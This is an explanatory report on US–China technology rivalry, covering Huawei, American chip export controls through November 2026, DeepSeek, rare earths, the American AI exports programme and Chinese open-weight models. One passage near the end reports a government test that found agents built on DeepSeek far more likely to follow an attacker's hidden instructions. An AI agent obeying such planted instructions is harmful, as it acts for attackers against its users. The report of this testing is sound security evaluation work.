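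The countries that exclude Huawei from 5G are mostly American allies. Australia barred it in 2018, Japan's main operators left it out, and Sweden and Canada followed with bans in 2020 and 2022. Britain decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of its networks. It reversed this in July, after the American chip rule made Huawei's future supplies uncertain, and ordered operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The government expected this to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. In 2024, German operators agreed to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks but could keep Chinese antennas.

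Brazil did not bar Huawei from its commercial 5G networks, and Malaysia's U Mobile signed preliminary agreements with both Huawei and ZTE. TelecomLead's *Huawei Achieves 41% Global Telecom Equipment Market Share* (2026) reports that Huawei has been expanding in Asia, the Middle East, Africa and parts of Europe. The 41 percent in its title excludes North America. Many network executives rate Huawei's technology highly and would buy it if they could, according to TelecomTV's *Huawei still the one to catch in global telco tech sector* (2026), although some won't say so on the record.

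### Who gained and who lost

Few companies led mobile telephony for more than one or two network generations. Nokia was the largest phone maker in the 2G and early 3G years, but by 2014 it had sold its phone business to Microsoft. Apple and Google, which had little to do with writing the earlier standards, took over phone software. Qualcomm has stayed near the top longest, but patents expire after about 20 years, so it has to get new inventions into each generation's standard.

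In trade, the common standards mostly produced shared gains. Manufacturers could spread the cost of a design over hundreds of millions of phones, which made phones affordable in poor countries. American app companies reached customers worldwide over networks that Swedish, Finnish and Chinese firms had built. Ericsson and Nokia won contracts in countries that excluded Huawei's equipment, but they did not simply gain what Huawei lost. Ericsson's market share outside China was about two percentage points lower in 2024 than in 2021, according to the Signal Integrity Journal. Competition in phones was closer to zero-sum, since Apple briefly became the top seller in China after Huawei's phone sales collapsed. Security is also closer to zero-sum, because a country that fears spying through its rival's equipment gains nothing from the rival's success.

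### How far AI resembles telephony

Customers of competing phone companies can call each other only because the networks work together. AI models don't need to work together, because someone using an American model can send its text or code to someone using a Chinese one. Governments therefore have less reason to agree on one standard for models, and it's hard to see how a company could collect a royalty on every model as Qualcomm did on phones. Some shared conventions exist, such as the Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting models to outside data and tools, but anyone may use it for free.

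Customers depend more on chip software and cloud services. Developers have written much of their AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its own chips, so a customer who changes chips may have to rewrite code. A firm that keeps its data and applications with one cloud provider faces similar work if it leaves. Changing AI models is usually easier than changing chips. Nvidia and the cloud companies set their own terms, and competitors have neither a standards body like 3GPP in which to propose changes nor a promise of licences on fair terms. These suppliers could therefore have more power over their customers than Qualcomm had, at least until the customers find substitutes.

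Huawei's experience is more directly relevant to AI. When the United States restricted China's access to AI chips in 2022, it again used foreign chip factories' dependence on American tools. Huawei has since become one of China's main suppliers of AI chips.

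## American controls on chip exports to China since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce extended to all of China the kind of restrictions it had placed on Huawei and its affiliates. Exporters now needed a licence to sell China the best AI chips or the machines for making them, and the department intended to refuse it. These controls are the most direct attempt so far to turn a lead in AI into control over a rival. Three weeks before they were announced, Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said the United States used to be content with staying a couple of generations ahead in important technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

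### Chokepoints and the foreign direct product rule

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips but owns no chip factory. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, printing the designs onto silicon wafers. For the finest patterns it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, so a factory without EUV must expose the same layer several times to draw equally fine lines, which takes longer and spoils more chips. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it running. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it.

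Most of these companies are not American. The United States controls their exports through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to products made abroad with American technology, software or machinery. If a Chinese firm orders an AI chip of its own design from TSMC, for example, TSMC needs an American licence to deliver it, even if the chip contains no American parts, because TSMC etches and inspects its wafers with American machines. TSMC complies because it could otherwise lose access to those machines and their spare parts. The rule therefore works only as long as every advanced chip factory needs American equipment.

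The United States also needed its allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and in 2023 it began to require licences for more advanced DUV machines as well. Japan restricted exports of its own chipmaking equipment the same year. Chinese factories stocked up before these measures took full effect, and in the first half of 2024 they accounted for almost half of the Dutch company ASML's machine sales.

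### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's best chip, the H100, exceeded both limits. Nvidia then made a version for China, the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but had slower links to other chips, and sold it legally for roughly seven months in 2023.

The Commerce Department closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the limit on links and relying on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The new limit was 4,800, with a further limit on performance per area of silicon to catch smaller chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security,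 which runs the controls for the department, said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy and to make advanced chips. The chip rule took effect on 16 November 2023 (National Law Review, 2023).

Nvidia responded with the H20, whose total processing performance (TPP) was far below the export limit. But its memory was faster than the H100's, and memory speed often matters more than calculation speed when running a trained model for users.

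*AI chips and American policy towards China (TPP calculated from the manufacturers' specifications)*

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3.4 | Stopped in October 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,800 | 3.4 | Legal until October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 | Legal until April 2025, then under licence |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | Under licence since January 2026 |
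| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8.0 | Never legal |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,800 | 3.2 | Huawei's own product |

On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and extended its controls over chipmaking equipment made abroad (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List (Kelley Drye, *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*, 2024). The Netherlands and Japan were exempt from the extended equipment controls because they had controls of their own.

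In January 2025, its last month in office, the Biden administration issued two more rules. One required chip factories and packaging firms to check who was really ordering advanced chips, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains. The other, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with different terms for different groups of countries. Allies and chip companies protested, and in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

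### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, which amounted to a ban. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. By then, Chinese regulators were questioning the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025.

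In December 2025 Trump approved the much stronger H200 in return for a 25 percent charge. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the chips travel from Taiwan through the United States, where the government collects a 25 percent import tariff. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the other conditions, which the Commerce Department published in January 2026. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and shipments to China could not exceed half the number that went to American customers.

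The Chinese buyers apparently helped shape these terms. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Teter testified that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, sent him draft security conditions in early 2026. Teter passed them to Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits, and presented their position on a call with American officials. The committee's Republican majority chose what to include in this summary.

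Few of the chips arrived at first. On 14 July 2026 Kessler told the committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Yet his department had approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for Chinese companies between December and May, according to licensing data reported in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. Beijing was responsible for much of the shortfall. A Georgetown University researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) said China had largely refused delivery.

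Deliveries grew in the following quarter, when Nvidia's licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, which include the H200, reached $2.4 billion. That was about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. On 17 November the company announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive five days earlier after reports about his private life raised security questions. The board reinstated him on 23 November, according to NPR's *Nvidia's board of directors brings Jensen Huang back as CEO* (2026).

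Around 600,000 H200s were meanwhile waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Reuters figures repeated in the Financial Express. This number is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in revenue, which would come to $4,000 per chip if it covered all of them, a small fraction of the normal price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold, or the number is too high.

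### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, the rules restricted where chips went and who owned them. Exporters needed licences for about 40 countries, and for companies anywhere with a Chinese parent, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A Chinese company could still rent time on Nvidia's best chips in a Singaporean firm's data centre, for example. The Commerce Department had advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

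The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end Chinese companies' large-scale remote use of American AI chips. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power, and data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct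 product rule for AI chips.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain because the Commerce Department had earlier asked Congress for a law giving it power over remote access, and Congress had not passed one. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

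Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year. At the rate of Nvidia's latest quarter, that would be roughly 10 to 13 percent of its total revenue. If Jefferies is even roughly right, China's access to American computing power depended far more on chips rented abroad than on the licensed chips Congress debated.

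### Smuggling

In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Investigators have documented individual cases, but nobody knows what share of the total they represent.

Enforcement has been slow. American authorities investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer, for over two years on suspicion of diverting chips to China before adding it to the Entity List in November 2026. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Teter testified that he ordered the block in October 2025. He also indicated that Nvidia may not have told the manufacturers who distribute its products in Southeast Asia. When the committee asked about reports that two firms proposed as intermediaries for H200 sales were smuggling fronts,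 he questioned whether it mattered if chips changed hands within China. It matters to the United States if the purpose is to keep the chips from the Chinese armed forces.

### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Huawei designs China's best-known AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures them. In August 2023, Huawei surprised American officials by releasing a phone with a processor that SMIC had made at what the industry calls 7 nanometres. SMIC used deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines and reached that level about five years after TSMC.

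Making such chips in quantity is harder. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that Huawei had raised the yield of the Ascend 910C, the share of chips from a wafer that work, to nearly 40 percent from about 20 percent a year earlier. Huawei was aiming for 60 percent, the normal level for such chips. At 40 percent, a factory needs 50 percent more wafers than at 60 percent to produce the same number of working chips, in addition to the extra exposures.

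Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026. These numbers are not a reliable measure of China's ability to replace TSMC, because some Ascend chips contain TSMC silicon. Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processors for intermediaries that concealed Huawei's role. Each 910C combines two processors, so that was enough for about a million chips, before losses in packaging. HBM supply also limits Huawei's production, because Chinese memory makers are behind the Koreans and Huawei has been using up stock from before December 2024.

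A single 910C has about four fifths of the H100's TPP but little more than a third of the B200's. Huawei partly makes up for this by linking hundreds of chips, which uses much more electricity. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American official, projected that Huawei's total output of computing power would grow quickly but shrink relative to Nvidia's, from about 5 percent in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. McGuire favours the controls and left out Huawei's Chinese competitors, but he assumed much higher production than Kessler had.

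The United States also leads in estimates of installed capacity. Kahl puts the American share at 70 percent and the Chinese share at 10, close to the 75 and 15 percent that the research group Epoch AI reported in its 2025 survey of AI supercomputers. Epoch could find only a minority of the world's machines, and Chinese owners have reasons to hide theirs. Neither estimate shows how much of the gap is due to the controls, because American companies also spend far more on data centres.

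### DeepSeek

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model close to the best American ones, and a month later R1, which reasons through problems step by step. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training took 2.788 million chip hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip hour, that would cost about $5.6 million. American investors were alarmed, and on 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Many commentators declared the controls a failure.

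DeepSeek's model is weaker evidence that the controls failed than it first seemed. The H800 was legal when Nvidia sold it, so DeepSeek showed that the 2022 limits were badly drawn, not that Chinese companies could do without American chips. The reported cost of $5.6 million excluded the purchase of the chips and, as DeepSeek itself pointed out, earlier research and experiments. Renting a cluster like DeepSeek's abroad would now require a licence, because 2,048 chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,800 each come to about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the 12 million threshold.

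DeepSeek showed that good engineers can partly make up for poor hardware. Its engineers designed V3 so that only a small part of the model runs for each word, and wrote low-level code to cope with the slow links between H800 chips. Scarcity may have forced these improvements, as critics of the controls say, but American companies could read DeepSeek's papers and apply the same methods to many more chips.

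DeepSeek's statements support the view that the controls hurt. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's for training while using Huawei's for inference. That December, DeepSeek's engineers conceded that their latest model had less world knowledge than its competitors because they had used less computing power to train it.

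In November 2026 the Indian Express reported on a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. American officials had already accused DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of using these chips. Such patterns may reveal the type of chip, but not where it was or who owned it. A developer could have smuggled Blackwells into China or rented them in Malaysia, which the Commerce Department's advice appeared to allow at the time.

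### Did the controls buy time?

Supporters of the controls say Chinese developers have fewer and worse chips than they would otherwise have bought, and must spend effort working around the shortage. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argues that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Equipment matters more in the long run because a chip loses its value in a few years, while a factory can make chips for decades.

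Huang argues the opposite, that restrictions give Huawei a protected market. Chinese companies would rather buy from Nvidia, but if they can't, they buy from Huawei, report faults in its chips and write software for them. Huawei can then use the income and experience to compete abroad. In May 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years, and he called the controls a failure. Both men have a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell to them.

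The controls sped up China's replacement of foreign chips, as critics say, but did not start it. China set up a national chipmaking fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set targets for replacing foreign chips. Beijing's reluctance to accept the H200 suggests that it would protect Huawei even if Washington lifted every restriction. Huang can reply that Chinese officials became so determined only after Washington cut off supplies, which is plausible but impossible to test now.

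The lost sales have cost Nvidia little so far. Customers headquartered in China still accounted for $7.9 billion, or about 8 percent, of its revenue in the quarter to July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Colette Kress, who was running the company while Huang was away, said that the November rule would not reduce total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for chips. Nvidia could lose more if the shortage ends or Huawei starts to win its customers in other countries.

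The remaining disagreement is about timing. If the next few years of AI development matter most, delaying China is very valuable even if it eventually catches up. If the gains come slowly, as they did with electric motors, the United States may have given up a market for a temporary advantage. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is the chokepoint most likely to last. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that generated the right light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. In that case, China would have been denied the technology for about eleven years, counting from 2019, which is a very long time in AI but well short of several decades.

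### Rare earths

China has its own chokepoints, including rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Some of them go into the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and hard disks. Rare earths are fairly common in the ground, but separating them is dirty, unprofitable work that other countries largely left to China. China mines roughly two thirds of the world's supply, refines about 90 percent of it and makes a similar share of the magnets.

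China had already used smaller chokepoints in the chip dispute. On 3 December 2024, the day after the American rule on memory, it banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. In April 2025 it answered Trump's new tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Carmakers outside China ran short of magnets within weeks, and in May Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week. The two governments agreed on a truce, and China began to issue licences again.

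On 9 October 2025 China greatly expanded its export controls, applying them to goods made abroad as the United States had done. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export goods from their own countries if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value or if the goods were made with Chinese rare-earth technology. China would review applications involving advanced chips case by case. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. Three weeks later he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, and China suspended the new rules for a year. In exchange the United States reduced a tariff and suspended for a year a rule extending the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms.

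Washington had thus set aside one of its own export controls to remove a Chinese one. Trump approved the H200 less than six weeks after that meeting. It is unclear whether rare earths influenced the approval, since Huang had also been lobbying for it.

Like the American controls, the Chinese ones gave the other side a reason to find substitutes. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Japan's experience suggests that such efforts are slow. After China held back supplies in a territorial dispute in 2010, Japan took more than a decade to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. When the United States restricted remote access to chips in November 2026, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures but did not specify them.

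## Chinese open-weight models and the American programme to export AI systems

The United States withholds its best chips from China while urging most other countries to buy American AI. Chinese companies compete for users in the same countries, largely by giving models away. American and Chinese suppliers therefore gain different kinds of power over their users.

### The American export programme

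In July 2025, on the day he published the AI Action Plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025). In it he predicted that AI would shape growth and security "for decades to come". He wanted the rest of the world to adopt American AI technology, standards and ways of governing AI, partly to secure "continued technological dominance". He told the Commerce Department to choose packages covering the whole AI stack and promote them abroad.

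The department set out the details in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Companies apply as a group, or consortium, which must cover five layers:

1. chips, servers, storage, networks and cloud services
2. tools for collecting and labelling data
3. AI models
4. security
5. applications for particular jobs, such as health care or farming

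The consortium can apply without a buyer. An American company must lead it, and the largest supplier in each layer must be a member. American content should normally make up at least 51 percent of the hardware's value, and Americans should own at least 51 percent of any company whose model goes into the package. The department can make an exception for a foreign company in its own country, so a package for France could include a French developer's model. An American firm may also adapt and support a foreign open-weight model, but not one from China or another "country of concern".

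Chosen consortia get introductions to foreign governments, faster review of export licences and referrals to federal lenders. A group chaired by the Secretary of State coordinates the financing, according to the International Trade Administration. *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the Washington think tank IAPS, lists the main agencies as the Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods; the International Development Finance Corporation, which lends and invests mainly in poorer countries; and the Trade and Development Agency, which pays for feasibility studies. Each agency applies its own lending standards, and the Commerce Department does not promise consortia a loan or a licence.

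### What had been signed by late 2026

Companies submitted 78 applications to the programme by the end of June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* stresses that selection brings government help but no export contract. Salesforce is also on the list, Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. From 30 November the department would also accept groups formed for a single deal, which need to supply only the layers the buyer wants, such as models and security for a government that already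 has a cloud provider.

The first customers appeared within days, during Trump's visit to the Philippines for a summit of Southeast Asian leaders, though all three deals were still plans. The United States and the Philippines agreed to work on supplying the Philippine government's cloud through the programme, according to a White House text in Tulsa Today's *Historic Economic Deals In Asia* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump unveils $17 billion of Southeast Asia deals for US firms* reports that an American consortium will help Malaysia build a government AI cloud, with $50 million from Washington. Brunei's national network company plans to award a data centre contract to the American firm Vertiv and spend nearly $1 billion with American suppliers.

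A larger commitment came on 23 November, when the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Qatar's national AI company can receive up to 100,000, and the other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run there. The department presented the deal as an agreement between governments and did not connect it with the export programme.

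*It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should use the programme to serve foreign policy, not simply to approve deals that companies would make anyway. By that standard, a sale matters most where the buyer might otherwise have chosen China. Malaysia is probably the best example. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would build a national AI service on 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. The week before, the U.S. Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips could break American export rules. If that warning led to the withdrawal, Malaysia was responding to the threat of punishment and not to the export programme, which didn't yet exist.

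### Chinese models that anyone can download

An open-weight model runs without contacting its developer once a user has copied it to a computer with enough memory. DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that allows almost any use. Alibaba, the online retailer and cloud company, publishes the Qwen models in many sizes, some small enough for a laptop. Moonshot AI publishes Kimi, Zhipu publishes GLM, and the phone maker Xiaomi publishes MiMo. Some licences have conditions. Moonshot, for example, required products with more than 100 million monthly users to display the name Kimi K2.

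Chinese companies have several reasons to give away models that are expensive to develop. Alibaba hopes that developers who like Qwen will rent its cloud servers. A free model also attracts attention that a little-known company couldn't buy, and outside developers find its faults and improve it. Another reason is probably the chip shortage. A Chinese company that lacks chips can't serve millions of foreign customers from its own data centres, but people who download its models supply their own chips. If so, American export controls have given Chinese companies more reason to give models away.

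The Chinese government presents this openness as an alternative to American dominance. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. The proposal appeals to governments that feel shut out, but they can download Qwen without joining the organization.

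### Measuring the competition

In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Such estimates measure the time between a closed model first reaching a certain level on a set of tests and an open model doing so. In January 2026 Epoch had estimated that Chinese models, open and closed, had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. That average includes 2023, when Chinese developers were much further behind.

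Such lags may understate how far open models trail, because developers can prepare their models for well-known tests and American companies sometimes use their best models internally for months before releasing them. Some of the followers' progress may also depend on the leaders. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company of using thousands of fake accounts to collect its models' answers as training material. If American companies learn to prevent this, the lag could grow. But a four-month lag matters little for routine work such as sorting invoices.

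Popularity is harder to measure. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, counted downloads of new open models, and a Stanford team looked at derivatives, which developers make by adapting existing models. The cloud figures below come from Synergy Research Group, and the AI computing figures come from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

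*Who is ahead, by four measures*

| Measure | Shares | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of new open models, year to August 2025 | Chinese 17.1%, American 15.8% | Closed models; most users in China, where the government blocks Hugging Face |
| New derivatives on Hugging Face, September 2025 | 63% based on Chinese models | Whether anyone uses the derivatives |
| Spending on cloud infrastructure, third quarter of 2025 | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | Companies' own servers; which models customers run |
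| Location of the most powerful AI computing, 2025 | United States about 75%, European Union under 5% | Who rents the machines |

Unaffiliated developers and other countries account for most of the remaining two thirds of downloads. Downloads are an especially rough guide to how much a model is used, because an automated program may fetch the same model thousands of times, while a bank may download it once and use it to serve millions of customers. The same use can also count for both China and America. If a Brazilian company downloads Qwen and runs it on Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud, the download counts towards China's share, but American companies earn the revenue.

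Usage data are scarcer. OpenRouter, a service developers use to send requests to many models, reported in December 2025 that Chinese open models had handled about 13 percent of its traffic over the previous year and nearly 30 percent in some weeks. Its customers care about price and like to experiment, so Chinese models probably have a smaller share in ordinary businesses. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere. DeepSeek was also popular in Russia, Belarus and Cuba, where American services are restricted or unavailable.

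### What it takes to change supplier

Early popularity gives lasting control only if users find it hard to switch suppliers. Muhaj and Kennedy (2026), in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, expect switching to become harder once a supplier's systems spread widely, because developers, data formats and purchasing rules adapt to them. How much harder depends on the layer of the AI stack.

Models are the easiest part of an AI system to replace. Most model developers accept requests in the format that OpenAI made popular, so a programmer can often switch models by changing a web address and a model name. Most of the work is in rewriting instructions that suited the old model and testing the new one on the customer's own tasks. A customer that has adapted a model with its own examples loses the adapted version but can reuse the examples.

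Leaving a cloud provider takes longer because the customer has to copy out its data, replace databases that only that provider offers, and rebuild the rules on which employees may see what. In the European Union, providers have had to help customers leave since September 2025. From January 2027 they will not be allowed to charge for it, but customers will still have to rewrite their software.

The choice of chip matters more to customers who train models than to those who only run them. Developers write most models in PyTorch, a free programming framework that can translate them for different makers' chips, so running a popular open model on Huawei's chips may need only modest changes. Training a large model on them can fail altogether, however, as DeepSeek found. Customers who rent a finished service do not need to consider the chips, because the provider manages them.

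A data centre can't move, although its owner can replace the machines inside. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) rates training as hard to move between sites because thousands of chips must work in step over very fast connections. Inference moves more easily but has to stay fairly near its users, and analysis that can wait overnight can go almost anywhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new site takes about 24 months to go from approval to running chips in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany, though individual projects vary widely.

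### A bank changes its model

Suppose a bank uses an American company's hosted model to read 20 million customer documents a month. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than an average word. Each document is 2,000 tokens long and needs a 500-token reply. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the bank pays $120,000 for reading and $150,000 for writing, or $270,000 a month.

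The bank considers running a Chinese open-weight model on 64 rented AI chips. At $2.50 per chip hour and 730 hours a month, the chips would cost $116,800 a month. Extra engineers would cost another $60,000, for a monthly total of $176,800. The bank would save $93,200 a month. If testing the new model and retraining staff cost $600,000, the bank would recover that money in six to seven months.

At half the volume, the hosted bill falls to $135,000 a month. The bank needs only 32 chips for its own system but still needs the engineers, so that system costs $118,400 a month. The bank saves only $16,600 a month and needs three years to recover the $600,000, by which time it will probably want a newer model. These prices are assumptions, but large users generally gain from running their own models, while small ones often don't. A small bank could still switch cheaply to another company's hosted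 model, including a Chinese one, but that supplier could also cut it off.

A bank that chooses an open-weight model does not depend on an American developer, but it still depends on the company that rents it chips. If the bank buys its own chips, nobody can take the service away, though it has to replace the chips after four or five years.

### Who can cut off whom

Suppliers of hosted services have already refused customers. OpenAI blocked access to its models from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operate. Countries that are not rivals of the United States can also be affected. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned it. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara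 went to court. Nayara had paid for the services, and neither India nor the United States had ordered the suspension.

DeepSeek could not cut off someone who had already downloaded its model. A Chinese developer or the Chinese government can only stop publishing new versions, as Alibaba already does with some of its strongest models. Users would keep the old model, but falling behind competitors would hurt them within a year or two. By then they could probably switch to another developer's open model. OpenAI, for example, released open-weight models in August 2025.

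Chinese developers do gain influence. Their models tend to repeat Beijing's positions on subjects such as Taiwan, and a school that used one might pass these on without noticing. Users with technical staff can partly correct this, as the American search company Perplexity did when it retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original avoided. The security risk is more serious. In September 2025 a U.S. government testing centre reported that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions than agents built on leading American models. The testers worked for a rival government, but anyone can download the model and repeat the tests.

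The United States can deny much more, because it controls chips as well as hosted services. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule limiting Chinese access to foreign data centres, threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the American export control system. Officials announced the rule and the 33 consortia on the same day, 16 November 2026, as IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* also notes. Exporters now need licences for Malaysia, among other countries, unless the buyer is an American company. Two days after the announcement, Malaysia had its promise of American help with a government cloud, but a Malaysian firm that wants to build something similar with its own chips has to wait for Washington's permission.

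This is real control, but each use of it weakens the case for buying American systems. Muhaj and Kennedy argue that governments plan infrastructure years ahead and won't build important systems on a supplier whose rules keep changing. The Trump administration abandoned the Biden administration's worldwide licensing plan without enforcing it, and in 2025 it banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allowed them again within a few months. Still, most countries have continued to buy Nvidia's chips, since nobody else can supply comparable ones in quantity. Muhaj and Kennedy's warning is so far more convincing for models, which have free substitutes.

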